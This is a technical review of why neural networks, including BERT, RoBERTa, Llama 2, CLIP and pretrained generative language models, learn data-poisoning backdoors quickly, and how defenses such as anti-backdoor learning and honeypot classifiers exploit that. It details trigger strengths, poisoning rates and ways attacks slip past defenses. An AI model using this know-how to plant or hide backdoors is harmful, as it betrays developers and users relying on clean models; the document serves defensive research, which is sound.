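The claim that gradients add up can be made exact for some models, such as very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. The neural tangent kernel describes these networks. For each pair of examples, it gives the inner product of their gradients, which is large when the gradients point the same way. A training step changes the network's output for one example by a sum of contributions from all the training examples. Each contribution is weighted by the kernel value between that training example and the one whose output is changing, and by how badly the network currently fits the training example.

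The linear example also applies in this setting, with gradients in place of input features. The network learns poisoned examples quickly if the trigger makes their gradients similar enough. In principle, the kernel could be used to predict how fast a network learns a given dataset, but only if the network keeps its initial features, which practical networks usually don't.

The slope that Cinà and colleagues used to measure backdoor learning is also a measure of gradient alignment:

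∂L/∂β = −(gradient on triggered test images) · H⁻¹ · (gradient on poisoned training images)

H describes the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. The test loss drops steeply when the two gradients align after this correction for curvature. The formula is reliable only for simple classifiers, and it measures speed in terms of β, not epochs.

Cinà and colleagues also concluded that a classifier has to become much more complex to learn a backdoor, which seems to conflict with the idea that backdoors are easy to learn. The linear example suggests how both can be true. A very strong penalty on large weights keeps the classifier's weights pointing in almost the same direction as after the first training step. If r·a² is smaller than s²(1 − 2r), the classifier then labels clean inputs correctly, and the trigger does not change its predictions. With a strong enough trigger or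 enough poison, even the heavily penalized classifier learns the backdoor.

Other theories describe only the finished model, not how it changes during training. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyzed a two-class problem with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise and calculated how strong a trigger must be for a chosen attack success rate. For a linear model with a small poisoned share π and a trigger of strength α, success depends on π·α², the same combination as r·a² in the linear example. With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success rate.

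Seddik and Seddik then added a single quadratic unit aligned with the trigger, as an idealized version of a network that learns its own features. The attack's success now depends on π·α⁴, where π is the fraction of poisoned examples and α is the trigger's strength, so with a hundredth of the poison the trigger has to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Reasoning from linear models may therefore underestimate how well networks learn rare or weak triggers. The calculation doesn't show whether networks also learn these triggers sooner, because it solves directly for the best-fitting weights and doesn't include training time. Seddik and Seddik describe Hayase and Oh's earlier work on backdoor attacks through the neural tangent kernel as a study of models with fixed features.

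A stronger trigger does not always help the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyzes linear models trained with a penalty on large weights, in settings with many dimensions and many examples. With squared loss, as the trigger gets stronger, the classifier's alignment with it rises to a peak and then declines. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-18. But in the earlier linear example, a stronger trigger always raises the poisoned margin in the first training step. A trigger that speeds up early learning could therefore conceivably make the final attack weaker.

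In that analysis, the best direction for the trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers are more effective in directions where the data vary a lot, but their formula implies the opposite, because it measures the trigger relative to the noise in its direction. The two theories therefore agree on this point when the formula is applied as written.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on how well a poisoned model performs on clean and triggered test data when the trigger is the same for every input. The bounds help explain which triggers succeed and when an imperceptible one is enough, but they concern only the final model.

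### Low-frequency functions

Another explanation is based on the shape of the function the network has to learn. A low-frequency function changes slowly with its input, while a high-frequency one changes abruptly. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, observed that networks usually learn the dominant low-frequency part of a function before the high-frequency part. Experiments in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) showed the same order when a network learned a sum of waves of different frequencies.

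*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) supports this with a calculation for very wide, shallow networks trained on evenly distributed data. The time needed to learn a component grows with the square of its frequency, so a component with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long. The calculation does not include a backdoor in the network or the data.

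Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to poisoned data in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with rare words or a fixed sentence as the trigger. They then split the model's outputs for clean and poisoned reviews separately into low- and high-frequency parts. On poisoned reviews, the outputs were almost entirely low-frequency throughout training, and the low-frequency error dropped quickly after some early fluctuation. On clean reviews, the high-frequency part gradually grew, and the low-frequency error dropped more slowly.

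Wu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the backdoor is learned faster because it is a lower-frequency function. But their comparison nearly guarantees that the backdoor will have a lower frequency. Every poisoned review has the same target label, so the correct function on poisoned reviews alone is a constant, which has the lowest possible frequency. The harder part of the backdoor is telling a review with the trigger from an almost identical one without it. This requires the output to change abruptly when a single word changes, and analyzing poisoned and clean reviews separately misses that change.

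The low-frequency account may still be right in a weaker sense. The trigger could produce a large, consistent response inside the network, and a slowly changing function of that response would be enough to separate poisoned inputs from clean ones. The account would then be close to the shared-gradient explanation. The evidence combines measurements with a general tendency of networks, and it does not prove that networks must learn a trigger first.

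### When no label is wrong

This question does not arise for clean-label attacks, because the object and the trigger both indicate the given label. Li and Liu distinguish triggers from spurious features, which are cues that happen to accompany a class in the training data, partly because the attacker flips the labels. That difference is absent in clean-label attacks, and their theorem on learning speed covers only dirty-label attacks. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) gives theoretical guarantees for clean-label attacks, but these cover how well the trained network performs, not how fast it learns.

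If the attacker in the linear example instead puts the trigger only on examples of class +1 and leaves the labels alone, then, ignoring b²/N, the margin after one step is s² for clean examples and s² + r·a² for poisoned ones. The poisoned examples have the larger margin however weak the trigger is.

A network can learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones even when the backdoor fails. A triggered test input from class −1 gets a score of r·a² − s², so at r = 0.1 the attack succeeds at this point only if a² exceeds 10s². With a weaker trigger, the loss on poisoned training examples falls early mainly because of the class feature. Once that loss is low, those examples have little influence on the weights, so they do little to strengthen the link between the trigger and the label. This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that a plain patch on correctly labeled images mostly failed to create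 a backdoor.

Their remedy was to make the images harder to classify, which also changes the order of learning. If the attacker removes the class feature from the poisoned examples, their margin becomes r·a², compared with s²(1 − r) for clean examples. The network then learns the poisoned examples first only if a² exceeds 9s² at r = 0.1, or 99s² at r = 0.01. These thresholds are lower than the 16s² and 196s² of the dirty-label case because no class feature contradicts the label. But the network is no longer certain to learn the poisoned examples first, and it learns them later than the clean ones when the trigger is weak or rare.

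## Does the same order appear in language and image-text models?

Most of the image classifiers described so far started training from random weights. Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned a lot about language by predicting words in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller labeled dataset. Some researchers have found that these models learn the main task before the backdoor, while others have found the opposite.

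### Conflicting results on film reviews

Most of the experiments use SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The trigger can be a meaningless word such as "cf" or "bb", a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, or a rewrite in the style of the Bible.

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted the language model RoBERTa-base to SST-2 with trigger words in some of the training reviews. On test reviews, clean accuracy rose before attack success rate did. Early in training, the model separated most positive reviews from negative ones, but it represented negative reviews with a trigger almost exactly like other negative reviews. Later, the triggered reviews formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

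Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model for different numbers of epochs, using an inserted sentence or the Bible style as the trigger:

| Epochs | Clean accuracy (sentence) | Attack success (sentence) | Clean accuracy (style) | Attack success (style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 35.2% | 93.8% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% | 86.2% |
| 15 | 94.6% | 100% | 94.3% | 87.3% |

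With the inserted sentence as the trigger, clean accuracy after one epoch was within about four points of its final value, while the attack worked on only a third of the test reviews. After a second epoch, the attack success rate was 87%. The runs with the style trigger used a learning rate four times as high, so the two triggers can't be compared directly.

An attack success rate of 35% also overstates how much of the backdoor the model had learned, because even a model with no backdoor mislabels some reviews that contain a trigger. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a model trained on unpoisoned SST-2 data. It gave the target label to 11% of reviews with trigger words, 22% of those with an inserted sentence and 25% of those with altered syntax.

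Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, found both orders in RoBERTa-base. They poisoned 5% of SST-2, using either the word "bb" or a Bible-like writing style as the trigger. They then froze the pretrained model and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time. With "bb", classifiers on the lowest layers fitted the poisoned reviews within about 300 to 500 training steps of 32 reviews each, while their loss on clean reviews stayed much higher. The style trigger showed a similar trend. The lower layers mainly represent words, phrases and syntax, which is enough to recognize a trigger but not to judge whether a review is favorable.

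The full model learned the main task first. Tang and colleagues showed this indirectly by applying anti-backdoor learning, Li and colleagues' defense that isolates examples with low loss. The defense isolated 1% of the examples, of which between 2.1% and 5.5% were poisoned after one epoch and between 13.5% and 15.6% after ten. If the poisoning rate was 5%, as in most of their experiments, low loss was nearly useless for finding poisoned reviews after one epoch and about three times as good as random selection after ten. Attack success rates were still between 67% and 91% with the complete defense.

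However, this test may underestimate how well low loss identifies poisoned reviews. Anti-backdoor learning pushes an example's loss back up when it falls below a threshold, and Tang and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. A two-class model that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69, so the two higher thresholds were above the starting loss. Those thresholds suit CIFAR-10 better, where the loss starts at about 2.3.

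In the frequency experiments on BERT, the error fell faster on poisoned reviews than on clean ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Naibin Gu and colleagues, which found that a language model's loss fell faster on poisoned examples too.

| Experiment | Model and task | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Measure | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, SST-2 | Words | 2.5% to 12.5% in related runs | Test accuracy and attack success | Main task |
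| Tang and colleagues, full model | RoBERTa, film reviews | Words or a sentence | 5% in most runs | Poisoned share of low-loss reviews | Main task |
| Tang and colleagues, lower layers | RoBERTa-base, SST-2 | Word or style | 5% | Loss of a small added classifier | Trigger |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues | BERT-base, SST-2 | Words or a sentence | 10% by default | Error in the low-frequency part of the output | Trigger |

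The different measures may explain much of the disagreement over full models. Test accuracy reaches 90% once a model classifies most ordinary reviews correctly, whereas the error that Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured keeps falling until the outputs also match the labels on difficult reviews. The poisoned reviews share a trigger and a label, so once the model starts to learn them, it can learn nearly all of them quickly. A model could therefore start learning the backdoor later than the main task but finish sooner. This would be consistent with the curves that Wu, Zhang and colleagues report, in which the error on poisoned reviews fluctuates at first and then drops rapidly.

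### Pretraining, learning rate and capacity

Zhu and colleagues noted that their results seemed to contradict the image experiments of Li and colleagues, and suggested pretraining and a low learning rate as possible reasons. They tested VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the network mostly learned the ten classes in the first few epochs, while the attack success rate for a patch trigger stayed low. Li and colleagues had started from random weights with a learning rate of 0.1, so the two experiments differ in pretraining, learning rate and network.

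Pretraining and a low learning rate don't always delay the backdoor, though. With a Blend trigger, neither a lower learning rate nor shorter training prevented the attack. Zhu and colleagues suggested that this trigger is harder to defend against because it changes the whole image. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, an attack that rewrote articles with a particular syntax also remained effective with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs.

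Pretraining plausibly explains the delay because it gives the model useful features for the main task before fine-tuning begins. In the linear example from the previous section, with 5% poison, the trigger feature must be more than six times as strong as the class feature for the poisoned examples to lead after the first step. If pretraining strengthens the class feature, the trigger must be stronger too. Tang and colleagues similarly explained the delay by the rich information about meaning in the upper layers of pretrained language models.

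The experiment with individual layers is probably the best evidence for this, because it changed only the layer and kept the pretrained model, the data and the trigger the same. On layers with little information about a review's meaning, the small classifier learned the trigger first. But the pretrained weights were frozen, so the experiment doesn't show how the order develops when all the layers change together.

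The evidence that a low learning rate causes the delay is weaker. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that training for ten epochs at a lower rate is roughly like training for fewer epochs at a higher one. When they lowered the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, the attack success rate for an inserted sentence fell from 100% to 60.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 91.6%. One would expect this if the model learns the main task first at any rate and a lower rate just leaves it at an earlier stage of training. A better test would train the same network from both random and pretrained weights at several learning rates.

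Zhu and colleagues also restricted how much the model could change during fine-tuning. They froze the pretrained weights and trained small added modules, whose weights were all generated from a few shared numbers. Using fewer shared numbers gave the model less freedom to change. In a test with one type of module and a trigger-word attack on SST-2, reducing the shared numbers from 32 to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

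The model also learned the main task first when it had 256 shared numbers, so the order doesn't depend on such a tight restriction. Limited capacity seems to prolong the early stage. How well limiting capacity blocks the attack depends on the trigger. With a single shared number and 12.5% poison, the attack success rate was 14.5% for trigger words and 48.4% for altered syntax. Raising the poisoning rate for altered syntax from 10% to 20% increased the attack success rate from 42.1% to 65.9%.

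Rarity may also be part of why models learn the poison later. Zhu and colleagues mixed 464 AG News articles into 6,920 film reviews, with no trigger. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the model classified 93.7% of test reviews correctly but only 83.9% of the news articles. After ten epochs, the figures were 95.0% and 92.8%. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because image classifiers trained from scratch often learned poisoned images first even when they were 10% of the data or less.

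### Defenses for language models

If a model learns the main task first, the trainer can stop training early or limit how much the model changes. Tang et al. and Liu, Wang et al. instead used a small part of the model to learn the trigger. Their defenses depend on what that part can learn easily, so they can work even when the full model learns the trigger late.

Tang and colleagues attached an extra classifier, called a honeypot, to the first layer. They trained it with generalized cross-entropy, a loss equal to (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the example's training label and q is a constant. This loss multiplies each example's usual cross-entropy gradient by p^q. At q = 0.5, an example with a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 10%. The honeypot therefore learns mostly from reviews whose labels it already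 predicts with high probability, and most of these are poisoned.

The honeypot trains alone at first. The main classifier then starts training and ignores any review on which the honeypot's loss is less than a tenth of the main classifier's recent average loss. On SST-2 with a trigger word, training the honeypot alone for 200 steps left the attack success rate at 100%, while 400 steps reduced it to 8.6%. This is consistent with the earlier finding that classifiers on the lower layers needed 300 to 500 steps to fit the poison.

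In the main SST-2 tests with RoBERTa-base, the honeypot reduced attack success rates from 100% to 6.6% for trigger words, 7.7% for a trigger sentence, 20.9% for Bible-style text and 22.9% for altered syntax. Clean accuracy fell by at most two points. The honeypot worked best on the lowest layers and became less effective from the fourth layer upward.

Tang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defense by making the trigger harder for the honeypot to learn. When they kept the true labels on half the triggered reviews, as cover examples, the attack using an inserted sentence as its trigger succeeded 18.3% of the time. When they also poisoned fewer reviews and used incomplete triggers during training, it succeeded 24.9% of the time, compared with 91.2% without the defense.

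The defense by Liu, Wang and colleagues combines a shallow model, built from the first few layers, with the full main model. It uses a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' predictions and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training applies the loss to this combined prediction. Suppose the shallow model gives the target label a probability of 0.99 and the main model gives it 0.5. If both predictions have equal weight, the combined probability is 0.99. The gradient on the main model's score for that label is then a fiftieth of what it would be if the main model trained alone, so the example pushes the main model only weakly toward learning the trigger. After training, the defender discards the shallow model.

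Liu, Wang and colleagues drew on earlier work, including the image experiments of Li and colleagues, for the premise that backdoors are easy to learn. They added methods for handling wrong labels because the main model could still memorize the labels on the poisoned reviews. With one of these methods, the attack success rate on SST-2 was 6.1% for trigger words, 12.6% for an inserted sentence and 23.0% for altered syntax. All three rates were lower than those for the model trained on unpoisoned data.

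Wu, Zhang and colleagues instead tried to make the main task easier to learn. Their defense freezes the language model and trains small added modules, some of which rescale their inputs to make high-frequency patterns easier to fit. It also uses a few dozen trusted examples to steer the gradient toward what clean data would produce. With BERT on SST-2, the defense reduced the success rate of trigger-word attacks from 94.6% to 12.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, attack success rates fell from above 96% to between 10.6% and 39.0%, depending on the trigger.

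These results are weak evidence for the frequency explanation. When the trigger was an inserted sentence and the model was BERT, the attack success rate was 19.0% with the complete defense. Removing the frequency scaling raised that rate to 20.1% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Removing the trusted examples instead raised the attack success rate to 75.2%. For that trigger, most of the protection seems to have come from the trusted examples rather than the frequency scaling.

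### Loss in models that generate text

All the text experiments so far used classifiers, including those on Llama 2, to which Wu, Zhang and colleagues added classification layers. A generative language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, at each position in a text. The loss on a document is usually the average over its tokens, and the trigger may affect only a few of them.

Suppose a poisoned document has 500 tokens, and the trigger determines only 20 of them. The other 480 have an average loss of 2.5. If the average loss on the 20 tokens falls from 10 to 0.1 as the model learns the backdoor, the average for the whole document falls only from 2.8 to 2.4. Ordinary documents can easily differ by more than that. Measuring the loss on just the 20 tokens requires knowing where the trigger is.

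Even the average loss over the attacker's response can be misleading. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, not from its own output. Suppose the model gives the first token of a ten-token refusal a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.9. The average loss is about 0.79, which looks fairly low, but the model would almost never begin the refusal on its own. The later tokens are easy to predict once the first is given, with or without the trigger.

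A model can also learn a backdoor while its loss on the poisoned text stays high. If the attacker wants the trigger to produce random text, the model can learn to do this without predicting which random tokens come next. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, the lowest possible average loss on new random text is about 10.8. A direct test is to generate text with and without the trigger and measure how often the model behaves as the attacker intended.

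In pretraining, a model may see most documents only once, so researchers can't follow the loss on a document over repeated epochs as they do with CIFAR-10 images. They can instead save copies of the model during training and test each one on new prompts that contain the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, using more text for larger models. The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly constant, so the share of poison needed in the largest dataset was roughly 1/43 of that in the smallest. They reported the same pattern in fine-tuning.

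Even if models of different sizes need the same number of poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, that number does not determine whether they learn it before their other abilities. Suppose 200 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, and a model learns the backdoor after seeing 100 of them. It would learn the backdoor halfway through training on any dataset, after 3 billion tokens on the smallest and 130 billion on the largest. By then, the larger model would have learned much more from clean text, so the backdoor could come later relative to the clean data than in the smaller model.

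### Image-text models

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions instead of class labels. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Cosine similarity measures how closely the image and caption vectors point in the same direction. It is easier to follow over time than the loss on a pair, which depends on the other pairs in the batch.

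*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) trained CLIP models from scratch for 64 epochs on about 3 million image-caption pairs. Most of the attacks added a trigger to 1,500 images and replaced their captions with ones such as "a photo of a banana". Although poisoned pairs made up only 0.05% of the data, the similarity between image and caption rose much faster for them than for clean pairs. At the end of training, a patch trigger had an attack success rate of 99.9%.

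The diversity of the captions may help explain why so little poison was enough. In Li and Liu's theory of convolutional networks, a trigger in 0.05% of the data appears in more examples than any single class feature if there are more than 2,000 equally common features. A large collection of captioned images could plausibly contain that many. The theory doesn't cover contrastive training, so this is only a rough analogy.

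Bansal and colleagues also tried to detect the poison by flagging the 10% of pairs with the highest similarity. That is about 300,000 pairs, so even if they included all 1,500 poisoned pairs, about 99.5% of the flagged pairs would be clean.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes a defense that treats high similarity between an image and its caption as a sign that the pair is safe. It first trains the image and caption networks separately, so that each groups similar inputs together. Then it trains on all the image-caption pairs once, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate for CLIP. The defense then puts the pairs with the highest similarity, which are mostly clean, in a safe set. The share of poison among them fell from 0.05% to as low as 0.000375%, about 130 times lower.

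The two methods select pairs from the same end of the similarity ranking for opposite purposes, but after different training. Bansal and colleagues trained both networks from random weights at an ordinary learning rate. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, the networks already had useful features before they learned to match images with captions, and they learned this matching briefly and at a lower learning rate. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' experiments with pretrained models, where the main task also came first. The two CLIP experiments don't show whether the earlier training or the lower learning rate caused the difference.

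Other CLIP studies focus on the representations a model has learned. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that after 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, pairs of images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. Bansal and colleagues found that adding a trigger moved an image's representation far from the original, and that fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs undid much of this shift. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) looks for poisoned pairs whose representations are unusual compared with their nearest neighbors. This method doesn't require the model to learn poisoned pairs earlier or later than clean ones.

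## How does anti-backdoor learning use the gap?

Li and colleagues based a defense, anti-backdoor learning, on the gap in their loss curves. The trainer lets the network learn the backdoor, uses its losses to pick out a few hundred images that are very likely poisoned, and then trains the network to stop giving those images the attacker's label. This requires no trusted clean data and no knowledge of the poisoning rate.

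### Problems with a simple filter

Li and colleagues argued that it doesn't work to use the gap in a simpler way, by training for a few epochs, deleting the images with the lowest loss and starting again with a new network. This is partly because some poisoned images still have a high loss early in training, which the average curves don't show. Missing a few can leave a backdoor, since the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, a filter that catches 98% of them still misses 100.

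Waiting longer gives the network time to learn the remaining poisoned images, but it also learns many clean ones. In the BadNets run on CIFAR-10 described earlier, 370 of the 500 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training were clean. Another problem is that the trainer doesn't know how many images to delete.

Li and colleagues measured what share of the low-loss images were poisoned only at epoch 20. They did not report it for epoch 2 or 5, when the loss on most attacks' poisoned images was already close to zero and many clean images still had a high loss. Their measurements therefore show that a late filter works poorly on CIFAR-10, but the case against an early filter is mainly argument.

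### Keeping the clean loss high

For the first 20 epochs, the trainer replaces the usual loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. While ℓ is above 0.5, the sign is +1 and training lowers the loss as usual. When ℓ falls below 0.5, the sign becomes −1 and training raises the loss instead. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 0.61, so this stage discourages the network from becoming more confident than that.

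The threshold is meant to stop clean images from reaching a very low loss. According to Li and colleagues, the loss on poisoned images drops fast enough to get past the threshold instead of getting stuck there. Whether this explanation makes sense depends on how the program applies the sign.

The published formula gives each example its own sign. If the updates were very small, every example, clean or poisoned, would then settle near a loss of 0.5. A poisoned image could get well below 0.5 only by overshooting. This is plausible because the poisoned images share a trigger, so one update can lower the loss on all of them, and because the learning rate on CIFAR-10 was fairly large, at 0.1. After an image overshoots, the push back up is weak, because the gradient with respect to the score for the given label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that label. This size is 0.39 at a loss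 of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01.

A program can instead average the loss over a batch and take the sign of the average. This is easy in PyTorch, the software library Li and colleagues used, because its standard cross-entropy function returns the batch average by default. The threshold then applies only to the average, so some images can have a very low loss as long as others have a high one.

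Suppose a batch of 128 images contains 13 poisoned ones, and the loss is 0.01 on each poisoned image and 0.55 on each clean one. The average is just under the threshold of 0.5, so the next update raises the batch's loss. The gradient with respect to the label's score is about 42 times as large for a clean image as for a poisoned one, so the clean losses tend to rise more. Ordinary training resumes when the average goes above 0.5. The clean losses therefore stay a little above 0.5 while the poisoned losses stay close to zero.

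The published loss curves fit this second version better. Li and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and found that a higher threshold widened the gap between the average losses on clean and poisoned images. If the threshold applies to the batch average and a tenth of the images have almost no loss, the average loss on the others has to be about γ/0.9, which is 0.56 for the lowest threshold and 1.67 for the highest. If each image had its own sign, both groups would tend toward γ, and there would be no clear reason for a higher threshold to separate them more. But the curves don't prove which version produced them, and the paper does not discuss the difference.

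### The flooding loss

Researchers had already used a similar method, called flooding, to reduce overfitting. It replaces ℓ with

|ℓ − b| + b

where b is the flooding level. Above b, this equals ℓ. Below b, it equals 2b − ℓ, so training raises ℓ.

If b and γ are equal, the two methods produce the same weight updates. Above the threshold, both losses equal ℓ. Below it, they are 2b − ℓ and −ℓ, which differ by a constant and so have the same gradient. This holds whether the sign applies to each example or to the batch average, provided both methods apply it the same way.

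Li and colleagues set both values to 0.5, and the two methods gave similar results against BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic. Local gradient ascent gave slightly lower attack success rates against Blend and Dynamic. The updates should be identical, so this probably came from chance or from some other difference between the programs. A later implementation, BackdoorBench's *defense.abl*, lets the user choose either method.

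### Isolating the lowest 1%

After epoch 20, the trainer sorts the training images by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10. Against BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, the threshold greatly improved isolation precision:

| Dataset | No threshold | γ = 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

The result was the same for all three thresholds, so the method doesn't seem to depend on choosing γ precisely, at least for this attack. This helps because a trainer who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't tune γ by measuring isolation precision. A higher threshold made training less stable.

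Li and colleagues also compared their isolation method with activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for unusual patterns in the network's internal representations. Both methods detected images poisoned by BadNets and Trojan well but did poorly against Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL. Li and colleagues suggested that triggers covering the whole image leave less recognizable traces in the representations. Anti-backdoor learning had the highest isolation precision for all six attacks.

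Another alternative was to train the network with label smoothing, which trains it toward less than full confidence in every label, and then isolate the images on which it was most confident. This worked much worse against the Trojan, Blend and Dynamic attacks, possibly because the network's confidence was similar on clean and poisoned images.

### Why 500 images can be enough

Even if all 500 isolated images are poisoned, 4,500 poisoned images remain among the other 49,500, a poisoning rate of about 9%. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated images and trained a new network on the rest, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

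They also tried nine other ways of using the 500 images, such as changing their labels, adding noise to them, or fine-tuning the network without them. The attack success rate never fell below 99.9%. With 20% of the training set isolated instead of 1%, retraining reduced the rate to 11.2%, and relabeling the isolated images with a network trained on the rest reduced it to 21.3%. These methods work only if they remove or correct nearly all the poison.

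Unlearning needs only a sample of the poisoned images, as long as nearly all the images in the sample are poisoned. The trainer minimizes

average loss on the remaining images − average loss on the isolated images

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the isolated images. If these images are patched trucks labeled "airplane", the network becomes less likely to classify them as airplanes. The patched images that the trainer failed to isolate have the same trigger and label, so an update that weakens the link between the patch and "airplane" raises their loss too. The network can unlearn the backdoor from a small sample because the poisoned images share gradients, which can also make the backdoor quick to learn.

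Training still lowers the loss on the 4,500 remaining poisoned images, which reinforces the backdoor. But each term in the formula is an average, so each isolated image has a weight of 1/500 and each remaining image has a weight of 1/49,500. The total weight of the isolated images is therefore 1, while that of the remaining poisoned images is 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09. If both groups respond to the trigger in the same way, the isolated images weaken the backdoor about eleven times as strongly as the remaining poisoned images reinforce it.

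### The schedule in practice

The experiments had three stages, although the formulas suggest two. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used local gradient ascent for the first 20 epochs. After isolation, they trained the network normally for another 60 epochs to restore its clean accuracy. They unlearned the backdoor in the last 20 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.0001.

Anti-backdoor learning used random cropping, flipping and similar image changes only in its middle stage. Every trigger therefore stayed intact during the first 20 epochs, which may have made the poisoned examples easier to isolate.

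The paper describes the middle stage as training on the full dataset, but a log that Li and colleagues released with their code suggests that at least one run left out the isolated images. The log lists 774 batches per epoch, apparently of 64 images each, which matches 49,500 images. The full 50,000 would need 782 batches.

In this log, the attack success rate stayed at 100% throughout the middle stage, so the first stage had not prevented the network from learning the backdoor. One epoch of unlearning then reduced the rate to 15.8%, and a second reduced it to 0.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 91.9%. The settings differed slightly from the paper's, with a learning rate of 0.0005 for unlearning.

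Unlearning can also work without isolating examples by loss, and so without the learning-speed gap, if the trainer has another way to produce triggered images. In a separate test, Li and colleagues started with already trained backdoored networks and 500 clean images. They used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a likely trigger from each network, then raised the loss on images with that trigger. Attack success rates fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 5.3% for BadNets, Trojan, Blend and SIG.

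### Results against ten attacks

On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training examples poisoned and 1% isolated, anti-backdoor learning reduced the mean attack success rate across ten attacks from 97.73% to 7.69%. The ten were the nine attacks in the loss curves and the composite backdoor attack (CBA), which builds its trigger by mixing ordinary image features.

Li and colleagues compared anti-backdoor learning with neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy.

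| Attack | Success rate with anti-backdoor learning | Success rate with NAD | Clean accuracy with anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 3.6% | 86.1% |
| Trojan | 3.8% | 18.2% | 87.5% |
| Blend | 16.2% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| Dynamic | 18.5% | 22.5% | 85.3% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 1.9% | 88.3% |
| CL | 0% | 16.1% | 89.0% |
| FC | 0.1% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
| DFST | 5.3% | 35.2% | 79.8% |
| LBA | 0.1% | 10.2% | 80.5% |
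| CBA | 29.8% | 33.1% | 84.7% |

NAD can repair a network that someone else trained, but it needs trusted clean images, equal to 5% of the training data in these experiments. Anti-backdoor learning doesn't need these images, but the defender has to control training from the start.

On CIFAR-10, the defense was weakest against CBA, Dynamic and Blend. Blend was also the hardest attack to stop on the other two datasets, with a success rate of 24.6% on GTSRB and 21.4% on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues suspected that Blend and SIG are harder to isolate and unlearn because their triggers mix with the background and resemble patterns in clean images. That may explain the Blend results, but SIG's success rate was only 0.1% on CIFAR-10, 5.1% on GTSRB and 0.2% on the ImageNet subset. How fast the model learned each attack doesn't explain the results well either. The poisoned loss fell most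 slowly for SIG, FC and LBA, which were among the attacks that the defense stopped most completely, while the loss for Blend and Dynamic was almost zero after two epochs.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' networks had a mean clean accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for an undefended network trained on unpoisoned data. These averages don't quite support their conclusion that their networks performed as well as networks trained on clean data. Undefended networks trained on poisoned data had a slightly lower mean, 83.6%, but the difference may be due to random cropping and flipping in the middle stage, which the undefended networks trained without.

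### More poison

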